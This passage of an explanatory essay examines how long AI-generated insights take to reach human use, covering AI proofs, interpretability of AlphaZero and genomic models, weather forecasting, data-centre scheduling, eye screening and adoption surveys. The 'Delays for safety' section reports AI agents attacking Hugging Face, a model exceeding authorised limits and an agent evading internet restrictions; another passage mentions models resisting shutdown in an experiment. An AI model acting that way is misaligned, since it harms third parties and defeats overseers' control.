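|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | 4 years | 29 years | Experts follow the method, but nobody can check it without a computer |
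| Kepler conjecture | 6 years | 16 years | The same |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 8 years | 31 years, of which AI needed 11 days | Experts follow the argument, though perhaps nobody knows every detail |
| Navier–Stokes, with a force | 88 hours | 17 hours, before the announcement | Incomplete after 12 weeks |
| Riemann hypothesis | Not published | 1 day after release | Incomplete, even for the author |

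Finding and checking proofs have both become much faster, but there is no sign yet that understanding them has. The last two proofs are only weeks old, however, and have drawn far more attention than most theorems ever get. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo drafted an explanation of the Riemann proof within two days. An explanation of a minor result among the 722 manuscripts may take much longer, or may never be written.

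How much mathematicians need to understand a proof depends on what they want from the theorem. They had published many results that hold only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Once the formal proof of the hypothesis passed its checks, they could use all these results without that condition, even if they didn't understand the proof. The checking time, *v*, for this direct route was about a day. The route works because mathematics has an automatic checker, which medicine and engineering mostly lack.

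Maynard and others had hoped for new ideas to use elsewhere, and for those they need a proof that people can understand. Anyone who studies the Riemann code already knows that the argument works, an assurance the Glasgow physicists did not have with their sapphire. Alpöge expects most of the argument to prove unnecessary once someone finds a simpler one. Simplifying Appel and Haken's proof took 21 years, and nobody has yet found a version that a person can check by hand.

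## Getting an insight out of an AI model and into human use

Mathematicians who want to understand a proof that an AI model wrote can at least open the file that contains it. In most fields a model gives only an answer, and the knowledge behind the answer is spread over millions or billions of numbers. People on the human route have to get that knowledge out before they can use it. The work has roughly five steps:

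- finding a pattern inside the model that might matter
- stating the pattern in terms that people understand
- testing whether it holds in the world
- teaching it to the people who would use it
- building something with it, such as a medical test

Finding and stating the insight make up the extraction time, *e*. Testing and teaching it make up *u*, the time people need to understand and check it. Building belongs mostly to the shared stages, because a company on the direct route also has to turn the model's output into a product.

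### How each step can fail

A search inside a model may find only what people already know. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked inside a DeepMind program that taught itself chess without seeing any human games, and found close matches to many human chess concepts. The finding matters for the study of neural networks, but a chess player would learn nothing new about the game from it.

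The pattern may also come from the tool rather than the model. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's activity into many features, in the hope that each will match one concept. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, discussed its problems with the podcaster Robert Wiblin in July 2025. Researchers train the tool to use as few features as possible at a time, and it sometimes does so by producing nonsensical features such as "starts with E but isn't the word elephant". The search can also use a lot of resources. For one family of models, Nanda's team used 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing as it took to train GPT-3.

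Stating a pattern correctly is hard because several explanations often fit the same result. David Bau's research group altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model gave train directions to Rome. The researchers seemed to have replaced a stored fact, but later work suggested that they had only added a much stronger one. When a user mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the altered model answered Rome. Nanda admitted that one of his papers had needed two follow-ups to correct its errors, and that he was still not entirely sure of the last one.

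Testing an insight from an AI model means checking whether the model uses the pattern and whether the pattern holds outside the model. Researchers can check the first quickly by changing one part of the network, keeping everything else the same and seeing whether the answer changes. Checking the second requires new data. For example, a model trained on hospital scans might rely on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. Even if researchers identified that pattern correctly, it would be useless to doctors.

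Teaching may become harder as models improve. In a comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah guessed that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, must contain abstractions that human players lack, though he called his remarks about AlphaGo wild speculation. He expected these abstractions to be extremely useful to anyone who absorbed them, but to take increasing effort to understand. If he is right, *u* will grow as models improve, even if better tools shorten *e*.

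### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The most complete example of the human route comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search that plays out possible continuations. For each position, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights, *v*. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

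To find a concept, they took a position and compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one that its search had considered. They then looked for weights that score the preferred line at least as highly at every step *t*:

*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*)

Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations along the better and the worse line. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Many sets of weights satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size. This leaves most weights at zero and ties the concept to relatively few activations.

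They searched in positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move, because the stronger version had probably learned something there late in its training. Two automatic filters then removed most of the candidates:

- **Teachability.** An earlier version of AlphaZero, which mostly chose different moves in the positions that illustrated a concept, trained on some of these positions and took a test on others. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
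- **Novelty.** Schut and colleagues checked whether the activations from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce the concept better than the activations from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 passed both. The novelty filter measures what people have played, which is not quite the same as what they know, since a grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get the chance to use it.

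All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved four new puzzles per concept. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
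|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters' results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error (a measure of how much chance could have moved the average) of 0.12, which looks too small. Any whole-number changes that match their counts would give a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than Schut and colleagues suggest.

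Other causes could explain part of the improvement. The new puzzles may have been easier, although Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think top players are less prone to it because they already look for unusual ideas. All four grandmasters received the teaching, so the study had no control group.

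The grandmasters also never saw the inside of the network. They saw only its outputs, positions and moves that researchers had chosen by looking inside. Testing whether the internals helped would require comparing these players with others who studied randomly chosen AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues made that comparison only with the AI student, which learned much less from random positions.

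Nobody can yet fully put AlphaZero's concepts into words, though the grandmasters seem to have learned to apply them. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked the opponent to push a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and still stand better. Schut and colleagues described the idea as well as they could, but warned that their description might not capture its depth and conceded that the link between this puzzle and another for the same concept was not obvious.

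The time each step took has to be estimated from publication dates. DeepMind's journal article on AlphaZero appeared in 2018 and the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* in October 2023, so about five years passed between the model and the first evidence of teaching from its internals. Extraction took up less than half of that time, because someone first had to invent a method. The preprint was published in a journal 17 months later. The teaching was the quickest step and probably took days at most, since each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total, within a fixed time budget.

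### How fast Go players learned from stronger programs

Go has better data on how quickly people learn from a machine. AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and professional games are on record from long before and after. Researchers can use a program far stronger than any person to grade every move. The grade is how much lower the estimated chance of winning is after the player's move than after the program's preferred move. A grade of zero means the player found the best move.

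Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, graded 1.3 million moves by Korean Go professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. On average, each move lowered the player's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. For 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, the players could study its games but could not run the program, and their moves hardly improved. Their moves got better after October 2017, when programs that anyone could run, such as Leela Zero, became available. These programs showed the chance of winning after any move and the likely continuation.

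A measurable gain therefore took between 19 and 48 months from AlphaGo's victory, and at most 29 months from the release of the open programs. These ranges are wide because each period gives only an average. Shin and colleagues conclude that the players learned from the program's reasoning and not from its moves alone. Players may instead have needed more than 19 months to absorb AlphaGo's games. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because every player got the new programs at about the same time.

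A longer record supports the timing. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analyzed 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play was almost flat for 66 years and then rose after 2016 and 2017. They also identified the first move in each game that departed from every recorded sequence. Before AlphaGo, these novel moves were 0.61 points worse than familiar ones. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel ones by about 1.11, so the gap nearly closed.

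The players might have memorised the program's moves without gaining any new understanding. When Shin and colleagues removed the 40 per cent of moves that matched the program's first choice, the rest had still improved. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, although by move 21, 99 per cent of games no longer follow the move sequence of any earlier game. Players also gave better replies when an opponent departed from the program's line. These tests rule out copying as the whole explanation. They are weaker evidence against partial copying, because a player can memorise a program's second choice, or the first choice of a program other than the one used for grading.

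Access to programs seems to have helped players improve. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) studied 749,190 moves and found that gains were largest early in the game, where positions are most uncertain, and that players' moves agreed more closely with the program's suggestions. Gains were also larger among younger players and in countries with more exposure to AI. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that knowledge advanced but diversity fell. The drop in diversity can fit with the rise in novel moves if players left the old openings and then settled on the same new ones.

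Go players also have an unusually strong reason to learn from AI, because using a program during a match is cheating. Shin, Kim and Kim showed that their measure could identify a professional who had done so. A company that can use a model's answers directly has less reason to teach its staff what the model has learned, so the speed of learning in Go is probably near the fast end of what to expect in other fields.

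### Outputs or internals

Daniel Filan, reviewing the 2019 post on Olah's views about a year after it appeared, treated Go as a test of microscope AI. Players had learned a great deal from Go programs. They had changed their minds about which corner sequences favoured which player, and they used the programs' estimates and suggestions to review their games. But Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that anyone had gained by looking inside a program, despite some research on visualising the networks. He did not know whether the programs had even learned the mathematics of the late endgame, the one part of Go that mathematicians have worked out well, which would have made researchers' findings easy to check. He could not tell whether the method had failed or few people had tried it.

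In 2023, the experiment with the grandmasters made his observation partly out of date for chess. The experiment is only a partial exception because the players studied moves, and nobody has shown that they would have learned less from other AlphaZero games. His observation may well still hold for Go.

His point also affects how to count the lag. In normal use, the program displays winning chances and continuations, and Shin, Kim and Kim call this display the program's reasoning. The players could read it without any interpretability research, so the extraction time *e* in Go was close to zero. They spent the months learning. People can gain an insight from a model's outputs alone if they can ask it enough questions and test the answers easily.

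### An Alzheimer's marker read from a model

Medicine has the clearest scientific case so far. Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA and the chemical tags that help control genes, and described it in a July 2025 preprint, *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*. The model can detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reported that Pleiades could identify the type of cell a fragment came from, and that fragments from brain and immune cells helped predict the disease.

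Goodfire then examined the inside of the model and reported in January 2026 that the lengths of the DNA fragments dominated its decisions. Goodfire tested this by training a small classifier on fragment length alone. Given one person with Alzheimer's and one without, the classifier would identify which one had the disease about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Goodfire described the work as a pilot study.

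Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page adds that the simple classifier also worked on an independent group of patients. It calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large general model that others can adapt). Goodfire sells the platform that produced the finding, so the claim needs outside confirmation. Cancer researchers were already using fragment lengths in blood tests, but the link to Alzheimer's is new.

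The finding went from model to published insight in about six months, compared with about five years for the chess concepts, but the question was also much easier. Goodfire wanted to know which property of the data drove one prediction. The chess concepts had no existing names, but this answer was a quantity that biologists could already measure and name, so no one needed puzzles to teach it.

The finding could still be an artefact, because the length of DNA fragments in a blood sample also depends on how staff handle and store the blood. If the patients' samples came from one clinic and the healthy volunteers' from another, a difference in handling could look like a sign of disease. Confirming the result in an independent group of patients makes this less likely, unless the same difference in handling affects that group's samples.

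Less than a year after the announcement, the evidence comes mainly from the pilot study and Goodfire's report on the second group. Even if the marker is real, researchers would still have to show that a test based on it helps patients. A ranking that is right 78 per cent of the time would probably be too weak to diagnose the disease alone, though doctors might combine it with the protein tests they already have. According to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, Prima Mente had to narrow down a huge number of possible signals before it could validate particular markers by experiment and move towards FDA approval. The human route may add little delay in this case, because the company needed a named marker for those later steps anyway.

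Other projects are at earlier stages. Goodfire is working with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, to look for new disease markers inside models of the genome. It has also released predictions for all 4.2 million genetic variants in ClinVar, a public database, with information about the basis for each prediction. Doctors could use these predictions without anyone learning a new general fact about genes, so they are closer to the direct route, with an explanation added.

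### Which steps AI can shorten

Computers already do much of the early work. In the chess study, an AI student tried out the candidate concepts before any person did. Testing one concept on a grandmaster took 12 puzzles, so testing 1,000 candidates would have taken 12,000, more than any world champion would have agreed to solve. Testing the 17 or so that passed both filters takes only about 200.

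More capable models should help further with finding insights and stating them. Filan doubted that the work of Olah's team would scale because people had to inspect the weights and neurons by hand, but AI agents might take over that kind of repetitive work. Extraction can be even quicker when models reason in words. When some models resisted being shut down in an experiment, a researcher on Nanda's team read what they had written while working and found, without special tools, that they were trying to finish their task.

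Faster explanations are not always correct. Nanda warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Some models will say that magnesium has a higher atomic number than aluminium, agree with the reverse when asked, and give reasons both times. An AI interpreter can make the same mistakes about another model and write them up fluently. People then have more statements to check, as mathematicians found with OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, so some of the time saved on *e* is added to *u*.

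AI can also shorten teaching, at least where practice is easy. Go players improved once they had a program they could query about any position. Schut and colleagues similarly suggested letting chess grandmasters play their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it responded. They did not test this, so nobody knows how much more the four players would have learned.

Real-world testing is the hardest step to speed up. A strong chess or Go program can judge a new idea at once, but no program can reliably determine whether a blood marker predicts a disease. The Picower Institute, a neuroscience centre at MIT, says that the model FINGERS-7B has identified new markers for the earliest phase of Alzheimer's, which can come a decade or more before memory problems. Confirming such a marker by following healthy people would take about that long. Researchers could do it in months if somebody had frozen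 suitable blood samples ten years ago and kept track of the donors.

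## Deploying AI outputs directly

People who take the direct route save the extraction time *e* and the months that Go players spent learning from their programs, but several steps remain:

- generating an output, such as a forecast, a diagnosis or a piece of code
- checking that it is good enough to use
- integrating it with existing equipment, software and routines
- obtaining permission from a regulator, an insurer or a manager
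- spreading its use beyond the first users

Generating an output usually takes seconds or minutes, so the formula *v* + *s* omits it. Checking takes time *v*, and the last three steps belong to the shared stages, *s*. AI-designed drugs spend most of *s* in clinical trials. Weather forecasting, data centres and eye screening have much shorter trials or none, but still have lags.

### Weather forecasting

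Weather services have long made forecasts by solving the equations of physics on supercomputers. A machine-learning model is instead trained on decades of records to predict the weather six hours later from current conditions, and it repeats that step to forecast further ahead.

The first competitive research models appeared in 2022. In February, Ryan Keisler's *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (2022) described a model about as accurate as the leading physics models. This held only on a coarse grid, and only when the model started from reanalysis data, which reconstructs past weather using observations a live forecaster would not yet have. In December, Google DeepMind's *GraphCast* (2022) reported a model that beat the most accurate single-forecast systems in operation on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures.

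The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, began its own machine-learning project in the summer of 2023. Its model is called AIFS.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | Keisler describes his model |
| December 2022 | DeepMind describes GraphCast |
| July 2023 | ECMWF researchers publish a test of an outside AI model under near-operational conditions |
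| 13 October 2023 | ECMWF publishes the first forecasts from AIFS |
| 10 January 2024 | A finer grid replaces the first, coarse one |
| 21 June 2024 | ECMWF introduces an experimental version that makes many forecasts at once |
| 25 February 2025 | The single-forecast version becomes operational |
| 1 July 2025 | The many-forecast version becomes operational |
| 27 August 2025 | ECMWF corrects a fault in the rain forecasts |
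| 12 May 2026 | Version 2 of both models replaces version 1 |

Operational use came three years after Keisler's model, 26 months after GraphCast and 16 months after the first public version of AIFS. Computing took up very little of these lags. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that training takes about three days and that a single graphics chip produces a ten-day forecast in two and a half minutes.

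Checking took much longer. In 2023, ECMWF tested Pangu-Weather, a model from the Chinese company Huawei, using the same starting conditions as ECMWF's own physics model. According to *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023), Pangu-Weather's forecasts were too smooth, their bias grew with time, and they predicted the strength of tropical cyclones poorly.

AIFS had faults of its own. The test version sometimes forecast negative rainfall. It also predicted too much drizzle and too little heavy rain, and at times more convective rain (the kind that rising warm air produces) than rain in total. Moldovan and colleagues fixed the last fault by changing the final layer of the network so that

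convective rain = *h*(*x*) × total rain

Here *x* is the network's raw output and *h* limits it to between 0 and 1. A raw output of 1.3 becomes 1, so convective rain can equal the total but never exceed it. The engineers could correct the mistake without knowing why the network made it, because they knew the physical rule it had broken. Even so, the first operational version had another fault in its rain forecasts, which ECMWF took six months to correct.

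Forecasters could also judge the model on events that were not in its training data. In January 2025 it correctly predicted, four days ahead, a roughly once-in-a-century snowfall on the US Gulf Coast. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan, in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0*, take such cases as a sign that the model has learned something about the physics of the atmosphere and is not just reproducing its training data. One storm is weak evidence for that, but forecasters can test the model against new weather every day.

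Two other conditions made the work faster than it would be in most fields. First, ECMWF could approve its own model, and ECMWF (2025) said at the launch that it would run the model alongside the physics-based one. Forecasters could compare the two and fall back on the physics-based forecast if the AI one was bad. Second, the data were ready, so much of the slow work was already done, as with the COVID-19 vaccines. AIFS learned from records for 1979 to 2022 that ECMWF had reconstructed with its physics model, and it still starts each forecast from the physics-based system's estimate of the current weather.

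The American weather agency NOAA launched its own AI models on 17 December 2025, almost ten months after ECMWF. One of them uses up to 99.7 per cent less computing than its traditional counterpart, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). Britain's Met Office was still assessing one of Google's models in experimental systems in November 2026, and its *Exploring future forecasting* describes physics as the foundation of the agency's forecasts.

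Seventeen national services have been working with ECMWF since 2024 to bring machine learning into their daily operations. ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction* calls this far more complex than developing a single model, because each service also needs suitable data, software and working methods. Nearly five years after Keisler's model, some of the largest centres use the technology operationally, but adoption is unfinished elsewhere.

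### A scheduling rule in Google's data centres

Google's data centres use a system called Borg to assign each computing job to a machine. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has free processors, it can't take more jobs, and the processors sit idle. Google looked for a better way to rank the machines with AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind in which language models write programs and automatic tests score them. It produced this rule:

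score = −(*c* + *m* + *c*/*m* + *m*/*c*)

Here *c* is the job's processor requirement as a share of the machine's free processors, and *m* is the same share for memory. The last two terms are smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use equal shares of the free processors and memory.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free, so *c* and *m* are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 2.5 processors and 40 gigabytes free, so *c* is 0.8, *m* is 0.1 and the score is about −9. The job goes to the first machine, which has the higher score. On the second, it would leave half a processor and 36 gigabytes of memory that few other jobs could use.

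Google tested the rule in a simulator built from past records of its data centres, and then on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen. After Google deployed the rule in all its data centres, measurements agreed with the simulator. Google says the rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of its total computing resources, capacity that would otherwise be idle. Outsiders can't check this figure.

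When Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) appeared on 14 May 2025, the rule had been in production for over a year, so Google must have introduced it by mid-May 2024. Google DeepMind did not say when AlphaEvolve found the rule, so outsiders cannot calculate the lag. The lag was probably short, because the simulator already existed and Google needed no outside permission. The rule was also low-risk, because it only ranks machines that Borg has already identified as able to run the job.

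Google's engineers preferred AlphaEvolve's rule to deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to choose machines by trial and error. The rule performed better and was readable code, which Google DeepMind says engineers can interpret, debug, predict and deploy easily. The last three advantages directly affect the time needed for checking and integration, though Google has not published an estimate of the time saved.

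The rule therefore falls between the two routes. Nobody had to extract it from a network's internal numbers, and an engineer can work out what it does in minutes. But Google could deploy it because it did well in tests, without needing to explain why it beat the previous rule.

Google does not always require readable code. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes another addition to Borg, which uses a learned model to predict how long each virtual machine will keep running. Google's engineers added these predictions to an existing scoring function instead of replacing the scheduler, which probably made the change easier to test.

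AlphaEvolve's other outputs took longer to reach users. It proposed removing unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. In May 2025 the change was part of the design for an upcoming chip, so it could have no effect until that chip was made. Other companies also had to wait to use AlphaEvolve itself. Anant Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google, wrote that it moved from a private preview to general availability in July 2026, 14 months after Google announced it.

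### A cleared tool for eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but doctors can prevent most of the vision loss if they find the damage early. IDx-DR is a program that uses photographs of the retina to identify patients who need to see a specialist. No doctor reviews the images before the patient gets the result.

The main trial ended in 2017, and the FDA authorised the program in April 2018. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. In a trial of 900 patients, it detected 87.2 per cent of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it. The manufacturer accepted legal liability for the program's decisions, which is unusual.

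FDA authorisation took about a year, but clinics also needed a reason to buy the program and a way to bill for using it. The American Diabetes Association first supported this kind of screening in its 2020 standards of care, according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. American doctors got a billing code for it in January 2021, two years and nine months after the authorisation.

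Price was the next problem. KFF Health News reports that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, set a national rate of 45.36 dollars per screening in 2021, while private insurers negotiated a median rate of 127.81 dollars. The camera can cost up to 20,000 dollars, so at the Medicare rate a clinic would need about 440 screenings to pay for the most expensive one, even if the software and staff time were free.

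Few patients have had AI screening. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites a study of records from 2019 to 2023 in which fewer than 5 per cent of patients with diabetes had received it. Modern Retina's *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, apparently describing the same study, reports that fewer than 5 per cent had eye imaging of any kind, so the share with AI screening would be even lower. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics use IDx-DR, but that does not show how many patients they screen.

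The lag from authorisation to routine use is therefore longer than five years, and its final length is unknown. Integration was still under way in 2026, when the maker of a rival program announced that it was expanding a link to Epic, a widely used medical records system, so that doctors could order a screening and see the result in the same place (Retinal Physician's *DR screening integrated into Epic EMR*). The program produces a result in less than a minute.

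Eye screening is also one of the more advanced cases. *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence* counted only two machine-learning programs with a permanent American billing code, one of them for the kind of screening IDx-DR does. Even with a better understanding of how the network reads a retina, clinics would still have needed a billing code and money for the camera.

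### How widely companies use AI

Outside these cases, surveys give a rough idea of how widely companies have adopted AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites a US Census Bureau survey in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that rate, half of American firms would use AI in a little under five more years, but adoption rarely follows a straight line. The survey by Yotzov and colleagues gave about 70 per cent, but such figures depend heavily on which firms a survey covers and what it counts as use, so the two surveys can't be combined into one trend.

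Large companies are ahead in adopting AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with more than a billion dollars in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of respondents reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37 per cent. This fits the productivity J-curve but does not confirm it.

The best evidence on where the gains disappear comes from software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who began using AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier, because many supposed non-users at the time of the study might have been using AI privately.

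| Measure of activity | Increase after adopting all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes to the code) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

The tools ranged from code completion to agents that work alone. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to work people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so extra code does little to replace the time people spend reviewing it.

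A simplified version of their model shows what this implies. Let *X* be the code that reaches reviewers and *H* the reviewers' effort, both equal to 1 at the start and equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25, finished output is

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI triples the amount of code (*X*) and *H* stays the same, output rises by 24 per cent. Even with unlimited code, output would rise by only 26 per cent. Beyond a certain point, only more or faster reviewing shortens the lag.

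Finished software also needs users. Demirer and colleagues generally found more new apps on four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in the total use of new apps in the first three months after release. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data can't distinguish the two. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where finding users is less of a problem. The developers in the study chose when to adopt the tools, so some of the increase in coding may reflect plans they already had, although the researchers reduced this problem by matching developers on their earlier activity.

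### Delays for safety

A developer also has to check the model itself before releasing it. In 2026 OpenAI delayed its work several times for this reason. In July it found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning for its latest models, which prepares them for release, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

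GPT-6 Astra began to reach selected customers on 3 September. OpenAI had planned to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. It shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Around the same time, the company paused further training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

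A two-week delay is short by medical standards, but AI developers often release new models within months of each other. The later delays had no announced end date. They also hold up every use of the model at once, because customers cannot integrate it before its release. These delays add to *v* and may grow as models do more by themselves, since developers must then check the models' actions as well as their answers.

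### Rodney Brooks's case for slow deployment

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that people expect technology to spread faster than it does because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds. A research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype can then grow within months. Large-scale deployment takes 20 years or more, even for software, which costs nothing to copy. Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years.

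His main software example is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began in 1969. Linux, a free version, dates from 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. His hardware example is self-driving cars. He saw a talk about one on a motorway near Munich in 1987 and rode in a predecessor of Waymo's cars in 2012. A recent Waymo ride took him to the wrong address. Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a small fraction of the city's cars.

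Brooks gives reasons for the lag as well as examples. Some companies wait to see how a product works for others, and some do not want to change how they operate. Supply chains and customer support also take enormous effort to build. The eye-screening case and the electrification of factories both fit this explanation well.

Brooks's numbers are less secure, because he chose the examples and often picked a late event as the end of the cycle. He ended the Linux cycle with Microsoft's adoption, when hundreds of millions of phones already ran on Linux. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks answered that people had made the same mistake about every technology he had described, which is a reason for caution but doesn't address the evidence. Comin and Hobijn's finding that lags have shrunk supports the reader, but it covers only a technology's first arrival, and Brooks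 is writing about widespread use.

Consumers have taken up generative AI unusually fast. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024, 21 months after the release of ChatGPT, and found that about 39 per cent had used the technology. They estimated that adoption had reached about 20 per cent for the internet two years after it opened to the mass market, and for personal computers after three years.

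The comparison favours AI because its users already had computers, phones and internet connections, and could try a chatbot for free. They also skipped most of the steps that slow adoption in a hospital or a weather service. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe needs no permission, has no systems to integrate and can check the result by cooking it. In the same survey, generative AI was assisting only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours in the United States, which suggests that early use was shallow.

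## Whether understanding or later steps take most of the time

The slow adoption of AI eye screening suggests that faster understanding saves little time. But understanding can affect whether later steps succeed, and a failed drug trial also wastes years.

### The speed-up formula

Suppose understanding takes a share *f* of the time from discovery to use, and researchers find a way to do it *k* times faster. The whole path then becomes faster by a factor of

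1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can work on at the same time.

If understanding takes 3 years of a 17-year path, *f* is 3/17, or about 0.18. Doubling the speed of understanding would cut the path to 15.5 years, making it 1.1 times as fast. Even instant understanding would leave 14 years, making the path only about 1.2 times as fast. Halving the other 14 years instead would cut the path to 10 years, making it 1.7 times as fast.

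The 3 years are only an illustration, since Balas and Boren's 17 years start with a finished study. Rentosertib, the AI-designed lung drug, is a real case with a similar result. If Insilico had designed the molecule instantly instead of in 18 months, the drug's estimated 11-year path would have taken 9.5 years, making it 1.16 times as fast.

Faster understanding helps much more where understanding takes nearly all the time, as it does for a mathematician who wants to know why a theorem is true. If *f* is 0.95, making understanding ten times faster makes the whole path nearly seven times as fast.

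### Overlapping stages

The formula assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends. In the table, understanding still takes 3 years and the later steps 14, but some of the work overlaps.

| Arrangement | Total (years) | Total with instant understanding | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 17 | 14 | 1.21 |
| Later steps begin after one year of understanding | 15 | 14 | 1.07 |
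| Two years of other preparation run alongside understanding | 17 | 16 | 1.06 |
| Later steps overlap with one another and take 7 years | 10 | 7 | 1.43 |

Faster understanding saves less time when other necessary work can go on at the same time. If understanding takes three years, and a company can use two of them to build the factory it needs for testing, instant understanding saves only one year, because testing must still wait for the factory.

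Understanding matters more when the later steps overlap, because it takes up a larger share of the shorter total time. The makers of the COVID-19 vaccines overlapped their trials and production. If scientists had still needed a year to work out how to hold the spike protein in shape, the 11-month lag would have roughly doubled.

The share *f* should therefore count only the time when a lack of understanding is holding up everything else. Studies that report only the length of each stage do not show when this happens.

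### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. In 1971, the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Patients had used the drug for 72 years without this explanation.

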